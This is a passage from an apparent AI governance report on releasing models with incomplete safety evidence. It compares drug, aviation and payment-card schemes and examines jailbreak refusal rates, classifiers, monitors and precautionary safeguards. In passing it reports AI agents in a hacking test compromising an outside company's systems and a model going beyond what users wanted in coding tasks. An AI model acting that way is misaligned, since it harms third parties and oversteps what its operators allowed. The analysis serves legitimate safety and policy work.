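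OpenAI therefore released Astra in stages. Full access to its cyber abilities went first to a small group that, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The more restricted version also went to selected organisations first, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that these measures would obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted in the long run.

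Astra is only partly a case of conditional approval, because OpenAI had already judged its safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were other safeguards in case the model failed to refuse. But a new round of red-teaming was still under way at the time of the announcement, and the limits on access gave some protection against any weaknesses it might find.

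The condition for widening access was vague. OpenAI told Fortune that it would watch how Astra performed among the first testers and expand access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". It gave no date and didn't say what results would justify or rule out expansion. The first testers were also defenders, so OpenAI might learn more from them about Astra's usefulness than about how well it would resist misuse by criminals.

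### When a rival has already released a similar model

A developer can also argue that its model adds little danger because people can get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model anyone can download adds minimal risk if it offers only abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

Tarn's earlier figures show how persuasive the argument can be. Expected deaths were 650 a year with an unprotected assistant and 38 with no assistant. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable assistant without a filter. Novices can now use that one whatever Tarn does, so the expected toll is already 650. If Tarn then released its own assistant, with an untested filter or none, the toll would stay the same as long as the number of attempts did.

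But the rival can say the same about Tarn. Once both unprotected assistants are on the market, withdrawing only one would save nobody, while withdrawing both would save 612 lives a year. Each company can truthfully report that it adds no risk because it assumes the other's product will stay on the market.

The comparison is also hard to make well. The open-weight framework finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, and that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm a model will eventually cause. It does suggest using the comparison to decide how much checking a release needs. A downloadable model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one far behind them would get a simpler evaluation.

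The comparative argument is the basis for an exception in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area of capability. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and be able to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

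OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the clause, describes a stricter first step, in which OpenAI would confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed". A dangerous model that hardly anyone could use might not change it. Under either description, OpenAI would need good evidence about another company's safeguards. That evidence can go out of date as quickly as evidence about OpenAI's own safeguards, since the other company may fix its filter the following week.

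The limit on overall risk may do little to restrict releases in practice. As Tarn's figures show, almost any release seems to add no risk once an equally capable model is available without safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a firmer limit, but its level depends on the least careful developer. If the rival has no filter, a filter that delays attackers by an afternoon meets the requirement. The clause also has no end date and no rule on whether OpenAI must restore its usual safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws the model.

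A rival's release doesn't change which models count as dangerous. OpenAI measures its High threshold for biology against the tools available in 2021, so a model that meets the threshold still meets it after rivals catch up. But rivals can influence the release decision without any announcement, because the Safety Advisory Group considers their models whenever it judges safeguards. The framework doesn't define where this judgement ends and a formal adjustment begins.

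Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI may change or remove it, because the company has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

Anthropic uses the comparative argument differently. If it finds that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is small. These rules don't require Anthropic to be more protective than a rival, but it has promised to maintain its 2025 biology protections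 whatever rivals do.

This kind of disclosure lets readers see both the absolute and relative figures. In Tarn's case, the report would have to mention the 650 deaths as well as the zero. GovAI would rather companies be honest about their constraints than maintain commitments they won't follow, but it worries that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own.

### Four older schemes

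Regulators and industries have long allowed people to use products whose safety evidence is incomplete or whose safeguards are only partly working. Medicine, aviation and payment-card security all have written rules for this. The table compares those rules with OpenAI's clause.

| Scheme | What triggers it | What substitutes for the missing proof or part | When it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
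| US accelerated approval | A drug for a serious condition has promising early results | A measure reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as tumour shrinkage | No automatic end; the maker must run a confirming trial | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| EU conditional authorisation | A drug meets an unmet medical need but the data are incomplete | Early data in which benefits outweigh risks, and a duty to finish the studies | After one year, unless renewed | European Commission, advised by the European Medicines Agency |
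| Aviation's minimum equipment list | An item on the list fails | Limits on the flight and extra procedures | Usually after 3, 10 or 120 days | The aviation regulator |
| Payment-card compensating controls | A documented constraint stops a company from meeting a requirement | Other controls that give similar protection | Reassessed every year | Assessors, banks and card companies |
| OpenAI's rival-release clause | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards below OpenAI's usual standard but above the rival's | No end date | OpenAI |

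### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, partly because patient advocates had pressed for a more flexible standard. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer can take years, so the agency accepts a quicker measure if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The drug's maker must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if that trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

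Most cancer drug uses granted accelerated approval have gone on to receive full approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 such uses approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to full approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

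Those figures overstate the scheme's success, because conversion doesn't always mean that patients benefited. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 approvals from 2013 onwards that had at least five years of follow-up. According to Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit*, the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, but only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirming trials. So at least nine were converted without showing a clinical benefit, by the researchers' standard.

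One reason is that a confirming trial can repeat the weakness of the first. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, note that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the later trial also relied on an indirect measure. A developer could make the same mistake. If Tarn releases its assistant because the filter blocks most questions on a standard list, and then tries to confirm the result with a longer list, it still won't know how long a determined attacker would need to get past the filter.

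Confirming trials have often run late. Of the 46 approvals, 15% still had trials in progress after a median of 6.3 years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which studied drugs approved on trials without a comparison group, found that 18 of the 67 awaiting confirmation in the US (27%) had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. The US drugs that failed had been on the market for an average of five years before withdrawal, and one for just over ten.

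A missed deadline is itself informative. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirming trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs, and it advises doctors and patients to treat delay as a warning. If Tarn asked for a third extension to its 60-day deadline, a reviewer would have reason to expect less of the filter, though the delay might only be due to a shortage of qualified testers.

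Early access helped many people. Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, before the FDA had settled whether the drugs worked. These patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, but three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain. Fewer than half the patients took a drug for a use in which it lengthened survival, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent about $20 billion more as a result.

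The case for early release in medicine therefore depends on a few large successes. Nobody could have reliably identified them in advance, which is a reason both to approve several promising drugs early and to remove the failures quickly. For years the FDA struggled to remove failures. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but the FDA didn't finish withdrawing its approval until 2023.

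Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the FDA can require a confirming trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it must set the trial's terms by the date of approval. Makers must report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is an offence. The law also shortened the withdrawal procedure, and an FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the agency could now withdraw such approvals more quickly when appropriate. The 18 overdue drugs were identified using data up to August 2025, so the reform had not ended missed deadlines by then.

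Under European law, a medicine's conditional authorisation expires after one year unless the company applies for renewal and reports on its unfinished studies. An American approval, by contrast, continues until the FDA acts. The yearly deadline guarantees a review, but it doesn't speed up the studies, and renewal has been common. Of the 30 conditional authorisations granted in the scheme's first ten years, 11 had become standard, two had ended for commercial reasons and 17 were still conditional, according to the European Medicines Agency's review. Those that became standard took about four years on average.

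### Aircraft that fly with a broken part

An airliner can fly safely without some of its parts. For each type of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list of items that may be out of order. Each airline uses it to write its own minimum equipment list, which the FAA approves. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not looser. If something necessary for safe flight fails and isn't on the airline's list, the aircraft stays on the ground.

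The list states what the airline must do to make up for each missing item. An aircraft whose anti-icing heater has failed may have to avoid icy weather, for example. Mechanics may have to secure the broken part, and the crew may have to follow an extra procedure. The list also sets a time limit for the repair. The usual categories allow 3, 10 or 120 days, starting the day after the fault is recorded, and a fourth has limits specific to the item. An airline can get permission to extend the 3-day and 10-day limits, but it must tell the FAA when it does. Flying the aircraft after the limit and any extension have expired is illegal.

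The method's main strength is that experts decide what is acceptable before anything breaks. A manager trying to get a full aircraft out on time doesn't have to judge whether one missing heater matters, and can't easily persuade anyone that a missing item is acceptable if it isn't on the experts' list.

There is no count of successes and failures for equipment lists like the one for cancer drugs, but a Spanish accident shows how the lists can mislead. In August 2008 a Spanair crew at Madrid reported that a temperature probe was overheating on the ground. Mechanics disconnected its heater, which the list allowed because no ice was forecast. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died. The heater and the alarm both depended on the same relay. Investigators couldn't establish that the relay had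 failed, but the overheating probe may have been a symptom of the fault that silenced the alarm. The list covered whether the aircraft could fly without the heater, but nobody had found out why the probe was overheating.

Tarn could make a similar error. Suppose its account monitoring starts missing obvious cases, and Tarn allows itself ten days to repair the monitoring because the filter is still running. If both safeguards rely on the same model, the filter may be failing too.

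### Substitutes for a missing payment-card control

Companies that handle payment cards must follow a security standard that the card industry wrote for itself. A company that can't meet a requirement because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint can propose a compensating control. The current standard sets these tests for it:

- It must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
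- It must give a similar level of defence.
- It must go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements.
- It must address the additional risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement.
- It must work now and in future, and can't make up for a task that the company failed to do in the past.

In the standard's own example, which resembles a filter with a known jailbreak, a company's network equipment has a flaw, and the manufacturer hasn't yet released a fix. The company can isolate that part of the network, allow only necessary devices to connect to it and monitor all the traffic that reaches it. On a worksheet, it records the constraint, the risk, the substitute, and how it checked the substitute and will maintain it. An assessor examines the substitute again every year. Banks and card companies enforce the standard by contract, and they can fine a company or stop it from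 taking cards.

The "above and beyond" test prevents a company from counting one measure twice. Tarn's safety case already relies on account bans, so if the filter is unproven, Tarn can't offer the same bans as its replacement. It would need an additional measure, such as a person who reads every flagged conversation before the assistant answers. The last test matters for old evidence because extra monitoring this month can reduce the risk from now on, but it can't show that the filter worked during the months when nobody tested it.

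### Conditions that suit an AI model

AI developers already use several conditions of this kind. OpenAI's framework accepts "trust-based access" as a possible argument for safety, meaning that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy went further by requiring access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users, instead of the intensive red-teaming that public systems had to pass. Vetting works best when the group is small and the developer can check each member, but it does little if members' passwords are easy to steal.

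Tarn's tested filter made a novice's work take three times as long. A usage cap of three dangerous answers a day, instead of ten, would slow the novice slightly more. But something has to recognise which answers are dangerous. If Tarn uses the untested filter for this, the cap fails whenever the filter does. Tarn could avoid the problem by capping all questions, but few laboratories would pay for an assistant that answers three questions a day. Tarn would also have to stop people from opening several accounts.

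Extra monitoring is more flexible, but it can take a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing. Monitoring also has to lead to action in time. If a user gets everything they need from a conversation on Friday, a report that reaches staff on Monday is little use.

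A fallback to an older model may be the most reliable substitute, because its safety can depend on what the older model can't do. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes restricted biology questions to a less capable model, but a classifier has to spot them first. Tarn could avoid relying on an untested filter to do this by giving everyone it hasn't vetted only the older assistant. It would lose some sales, and it would need current evidence that the older assistant can't help with a pathogen.

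Tarn could also write its own minimum equipment list. The list might allow the assistant to run for three days without account monitoring if staff review flagged conversations by hand. It might allow ten days with one of two independent filters out of order, if the other has passed a recent test. The last working filter wouldn't appear on the list, so if it failed, Tarn would have to switch everyone to the older assistant at once. As in Europe's medicines law, permission would lapse unless someone renewed it, and Tarn would record why it had allowed any extension.

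### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Attackers respond to news that a safeguard is missing, whereas aircraft parts don't fail more often because an airline has announced that a backup is missing. If Tarn publishes a list that gives it ten days to repair a filter, someone with a new jailbreak knows roughly how long it will be useful, and others may hurry to use it. The three-day and ten-day limits in aviation are based on long experience of how equipment fails, and no developer has similar experience of jailbreaks. Payment-card security is a better guide because it also faces thieves who adapt, although the comparison is imperfect because a stolen card can be cancelled.

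Withdrawing a model doesn't take back any dangerous instructions it has already given. When the FDA withdraws a drug, patients stop taking it and most of the harm stops growing. But if Tarn shuts down its assistant on day 30, anyone who obtained a method on day 29 still has it. Conditions are even weaker for a model that people can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or enforce a deadline on them. The length of a conditional release should therefore depend on how much an attacker could obtain before Tarn noticed. Sixty days might be tolerable if a novice needs months of help, but far too long if a few answers are enough.

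The people at risk are also different. A cancer patient who takes a drug on early evidence is usually seriously ill, stands to gain from it and can refuse it. The possible victims of a biological weapon gain little from Tarn's early release, and nobody asks for their consent. An estimate that benefits exceed risks in total can justify letting patients choose, but it is a weaker reason to impose a risk on strangers.

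The older schemes also depend on someone outside the company who can end the permission. The FDA can withdraw a drug and the FAA can ground an aircraft. In AI, the developer usually sets its own conditions, judges whether it has met them and decides what happens if it hasn't. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, but many of the measures in them were voluntary, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The EU is a partial exception, since the AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer needs no approval before release, so no permission expires if the Commission does nothing.

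As with payment cards, the outside body needn't be a government. Tarn's largest customers, or the company that hosts its computers, could write the 60-day limit into a contract and cut off the service if no test result arrived. They would need to see the result themselves and be willing to lose a product they were using.

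## Whether safeguards count while dangerous-capability tests are unfinished

Tarn could set a 60-day limit on its release because it knew roughly how dangerous its assistant was. Developers often have to decide whether to release a model before they know this. Dangerous-capability tests take longer as a model gets closer to a threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Suppose Tarn's filter is ready but its biology tests are half finished. Tarn could assume the assistant is as dangerous as it plausibly might be, apply the safeguards such a model would need, and release it. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies the safeguards for a capability threshold before tests show that the model has crossed it.

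Applying the safeguards early is safer than leaving them off. The dispute is over whether Tarn's safety case may count them as a reason to release the assistant before anyone knows what it can do.

### The argument for going ahead

A safety case that relies on safeguards needs an upper limit on how dangerous the model is, and evidence that the safeguards are good enough at that limit, so it doesn't need an exact measure of the danger. If Tarn assumes that its assistant could guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, and shows that the filter keeps the risk acceptable even then, a later finding that the assistant is less capable can only lower the estimated risk.

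Waiting for test results before adding safeguards can also leave people less safe. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models. Researchers cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* improved a model's performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as letting it use tools and reason step by step. A developer that adds safeguards only after a test finds a dangerous capability may therefore release a dangerous model without any.

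Developers need some safeguards in place before they can safely test how capable a model is, because the testing itself can do harm. In 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised an outside company's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident.

The Google DeepMind researchers call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Precautions that rest on little evidence may prove unworkable, excessive or unnecessary. But a developer can't wait to observe a catastrophe before guarding against one, so it has to prepare for some dangers it hasn't confirmed.

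### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold, so a model could require ASL-3 because its tests were unfinished.

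Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the capability threshold for stronger protections. But that model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to apply the protections to its next leading model whether or not the company had shown that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they became essential, and it expected to need practice running them.

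Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3, and released it under that standard in May 2025 with the question still open. The unfinished tests were enough to distinguish it from Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less and, in Anthropic's judgement, was not close to the threshold.

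As a result of the decision, Anthropic used classifiers to check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. A slower system looked for jailbreaks afterwards, and outsiders could earn up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. To prevent theft, Anthropic required two people to authorise access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems.

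Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust these safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. A reader of a critical post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, was confused about how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from saying that it had. The safeguards would be the same on release day either way, but under the provisional wording the developer can later remove them without having to admit that an earlier finding was wrong.

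Anthropic's policy still required it to determine, before releasing Claude Opus 4, that the model did not need ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. Without that finding, Anthropic would have had no reason to think that ASL-3 was enough.

### OpenAI's practice and the Astra decision

OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. At least one of the GPT-5.6 models scored above OpenAI's marks on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, though two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI "precautionarily" treated the whole family as High. It added that further studies of how much a model helps people doing real laboratory work might change this conclusion.

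The same practice affected Astra more drastically. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It immediately tightened security with isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

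In response to the finding, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring requirement, which already covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models of this strength used tools. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

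OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation before strengthening its controls, its staff would have spent 25 more days working under weaker controls with a model that could already break into well-protected systems.

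Astra is therefore good evidence for taking precautions early, but weaker evidence for giving safeguards credit before the tests are complete, because OpenAI held the model back until it had finished the assessment and strengthened the safeguards. The decisions to release Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.6 do depend on giving that credit, because Anthropic and OpenAI released them with a question about each model's biological abilities still open.

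### Two routes to a safety case

The DeepMind researchers describe two ways to make a safety case against misuse. A developer can make an inability argument, which says that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, but only once its capability tests are finished. It can instead make a red-teaming argument, in which it accepts that the model is dangerous and attacks its own safeguards to show that they reduce the risk enough. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous is choosing the red-teaming argument, and it might seem to no longer need capability tests.

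A developer needs capability evidence even to choose its safeguards, because who might misuse the model and what they could do with it determine which safeguards to build and how robust they must be. The red team also needs a baseline for its results. The researchers treat a capability test as red-teaming with no safeguards to get past, so it can provide that baseline. If Tarn's testers extract a few partial answers from the filtered assistant, Tarn can't tell how much the filter blocked unless it knows, or assumes, what the unfiltered assistant would have told them.

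Red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but the researchers say that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more work. Tarn's estimate of expected deaths, for example, also depended on expert judgements that drew on capability tests.

### The argument for waiting

If the tests are unfinished, Tarn doesn't know what its safeguards have to withstand. For example, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the biology safeguards for Claude Opus 4, assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, an occasional jailbreak is tolerable if Anthropic fixes it quickly. The company expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days.

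How much help an attacker needs depends partly on how capable the model is. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and carry it out alone, but considered this much less likely than a long series of questions. If a stronger model could write such a plan, a safeguard failure on one day in ten would be far more dangerous. An unfinished capability test therefore leaves doubt about both how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are adequate.

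Counting safeguards before the tests are finished may also weaken a developer's reason to finish them. Once Tarn's assistant is on sale, a completed test might show that the filter is unnecessary, and removing it would please customers and save computing costs. A test might also show that the assistant is more dangerous than Tarn assumed, which could force Tarn to withdraw it. Tarn would therefore have a motive to hurry the tests it expects to go well and delay the others. If release were forbidden until every test was complete, Tarn would want to finish quickly and might test less thoroughly. Tarn could instead let its assumption expire after 90 days unless an outside evaluator has completed the tests by then.

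The most serious problem is that an assumed worst case covers only the dangers someone thought to include. Anthropic said its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help, or who tried to make weapons in ways it had not focused on. OpenAI identified two ways Astra could lead to severe cyber harm, misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and needed safeguards against both. A filter that recognises hackers' requests does little to stop a model that breaks into a system without being told to.

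Some tests may never be complete. OpenAI says that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It points instead to obstacles that a model can't remove, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI builds its weapons safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and a biology filter doesn't strengthen the argument about nuclear weapons.

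### How high the ceiling has to be

Some simple arithmetic shows when assuming the worst is enough. It uses the same formula as Tarn's earlier estimate, with "hazard" standing for the number of severe incidents expected each year without safeguards:

residual risk = hazard × failure rate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Tarn will tolerate 0.0005 severe incidents a year, or one every 2,000 years. Its tests are unfinished, so it assumes a worst-case hazard of 0.02. Red-teaming suggests that the filter fails against 1% of attacks.

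| Situation | Hazard | Failure rate | Residual risk | Within the 0.0005 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's assumed worst case | 0.02 | 1% | 0.0002 | Yes |
| The highest hazard this filter can handle | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0005 | Just |
| The assistant is more dangerous than Tarn assumed | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | No |
| It is also better at getting past the filter | 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | No |
| A separate danger that no safeguard covers | 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 | No |

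On Tarn's assumption, the risk is well within the limit. If the true hazard is 0.1, the risk is twice the limit, even if the filter works as well as the red team found. Tarn therefore needs evidence that the hazard is no higher than 0.05, though it doesn't need a precise figure. With a hazard of 0.1, it would need a filter that failed only 0.5% of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 600 attacks with no successes.

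In the last row, the extra danger is only a twentieth of the hazard that Tarn assumed, but it exceeds the limit on its own because no safeguard covers it.

Safeguards may also fail more often on a more capable model. The model might understand a disguised request that would have confused a weaker one, or answer in ways that the filter has never seen. The DeepMind researchers cite preliminary evidence that one type of jailbreak, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, works better on larger models. Developers can reverse the trend with enough work. Astra, for example, had a higher refusal rate after OpenAI used new training techniques.

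If the hazard and the failure rate rise together, Tarn's margin shrinks quickly. Suppose both turn out to be k times what Tarn assumed. The residual risk is then:

(0.02 × k) × (0.01 × k) = 0.0002 × k²

This stays within the limit only while k is below about 1.6. With a fixed failure rate, Tarn could have underestimated the hazard by a factor of 2.5.

The argument for going ahead therefore works only if the model is no more dangerous than the assumed worst case and the safeguards have been tested at that level. To establish the first condition, a developer has to rule out the next threshold up, as Anthropic did with ASL-4. Precautionary activation lets the developer skip the tests for the level it assumes, but it still has to finish the tests for the levels above. It should also base its hazard estimate on a model just below the higher threshold. If the hazard is 0.02 for a model that has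 only just crossed the lower threshold, it could be 0.1 for a model that falls just short of the higher one.

The evidence that a model's capability is below a given level can be weak. To rule out Critical biological capability in GPT-5.6, OpenAI used three tests of biological design, red-teaming, and outside evaluations. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, below the threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI set on expert advice and called preliminary. All three results were below their thresholds, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the thresholds are informed guesses about where a dangerous ability begins, and the tests measure only stand-ins for that ability.

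Testing safeguards at the assumed level is also difficult. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic offered bounties for breaking its new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged to be below the threshold. Its largest public test used earlier classifiers and questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic warned that the classifiers in the released product might be less robust. It also ran automated checks with near-final classifiers and a near-final model. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer for every prompt taken from an internal biology trial. The bounty programme moved to Claude Opus 4 at launch, so some of the most relevant evidence the release depended on could arrive only afterwards.

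A developer can partly make up for this by giving its red team an advantage. The DeepMind researchers suggest telling testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards so they are easier to beat. Tarn could also ask experts to write the answers a more dangerous assistant would give, and check whether the filter blocks them. That would test how well the filter recognises dangerous text, but not whether a more capable assistant could help a user disguise the request.

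Results from outside testers can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems, which combined model refusals with other safeguards, refused more than 90%. But OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's assessment, so the 66% may measure only the model's own refusals. If so, it is weak evidence about the complete set of safeguards, which a safety case has to defend.

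### Limited access while testing continues

A developer can also limit a model to a few users while learning more about it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. The US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology had reportedly raised concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relayed a report that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile groups could use the models.

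OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for cyber. The model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but it had not produced a complete attack on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing the model in stages. Outside experts continued to attack the safeguards during the preview.

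Limited access reduces the hazard directly, because fewer people can attempt misuse. Suppose Tarn's true hazard is 0.1, five times what it assumed, but releasing the assistant to only 20 vetted companies cuts the number of attempts to a twentieth. The hazard falls to 0.005, and if the filter fails 1% of the time, the residual risk is 0.00005, a tenth of the limit. Even if the filter failed 10% of the time, the risk would only just reach the limit. Tarn could therefore be badly wrong about both the assistant and the filter without exceeding the limit, provided the vetting worked.

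Vetting users does less to prevent harm from the model's own behaviour, since a single honest company might run thousands of agents. Such behaviour was a concern with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI found more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, although it rarely did so.

The value of a preview depends on the condition for ending it. Axios reported that the government supported a wider launch unless the additional testing raised concerns, but neither Axios nor OpenAI's announcement specified what result would delay one. OpenAI also argued against making government-controlled access the usual practice, saying it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others.

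The system card for the wider launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That might be enough time to discover a glaring weakness in the safeguards, but the model's biology rating was still unsettled, since OpenAI allowed that laboratory studies might change it. A preview can end on schedule before the question that justified it is answered, and the safety case then depends on the assumed ceiling again.

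### When tests can no longer rule a capability out

Precautionary activation is supposed to be temporary, but some of the tests that could end it are becoming less informative. On two of the four laboratory-knowledge tests, the best GPT-5.6 score was lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI thought the tests might be saturated, meaning that models now do so well that small differences between scores are noise. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

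A low score on OpenAI's routine tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Once every new model scores high, the developer can't use those tests to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and has to keep the precautionary safeguards on indefinitely or find a better test.

Harder tests take longer and still leave room for doubt. To rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model search widely used software for flaws over several days, using a great deal of computing. The model found promising flaws but never completed an attack. Its main weakness was poor judgement about which flaws to pursue, which a skilled person could supply. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires the model to work without human help, so an attack that needed such guidance wouldn't count. That attack could still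 do great damage, so a developer can correctly rule out a threshold and still underestimate the hazard.

The DeepMind researchers see no clear point at which a developer has tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. The cautious choice would be to try harder than any attacker, but they think this is probably a poor use of effort. Developers also set warning thresholds, called safety buffers, some months of progress or some amount of computing below the real threshold. Safety buffers give developers time to prepare safeguards, but they work only while tests can still measure how close a model is to the real threshold.

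The difficulty is greatest at the highest capability level. Anthropic could treat Claude Opus 4 as ASL-3 because it had ruled out ASL-4, and OpenAI could treat GPT-5.6 as High in biology because the models had not reached Critical. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI has no further threshold to rule out for Astra or its successors. Two models could both be rated Critical with hazards as different as 0.02 and 0.1. OpenAI can test its safeguards on Astra and limit who uses its strongest abilities, but a more capable successor would need new tests even if its rating stayed the same.

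## What safeguard tests show and how long the results last

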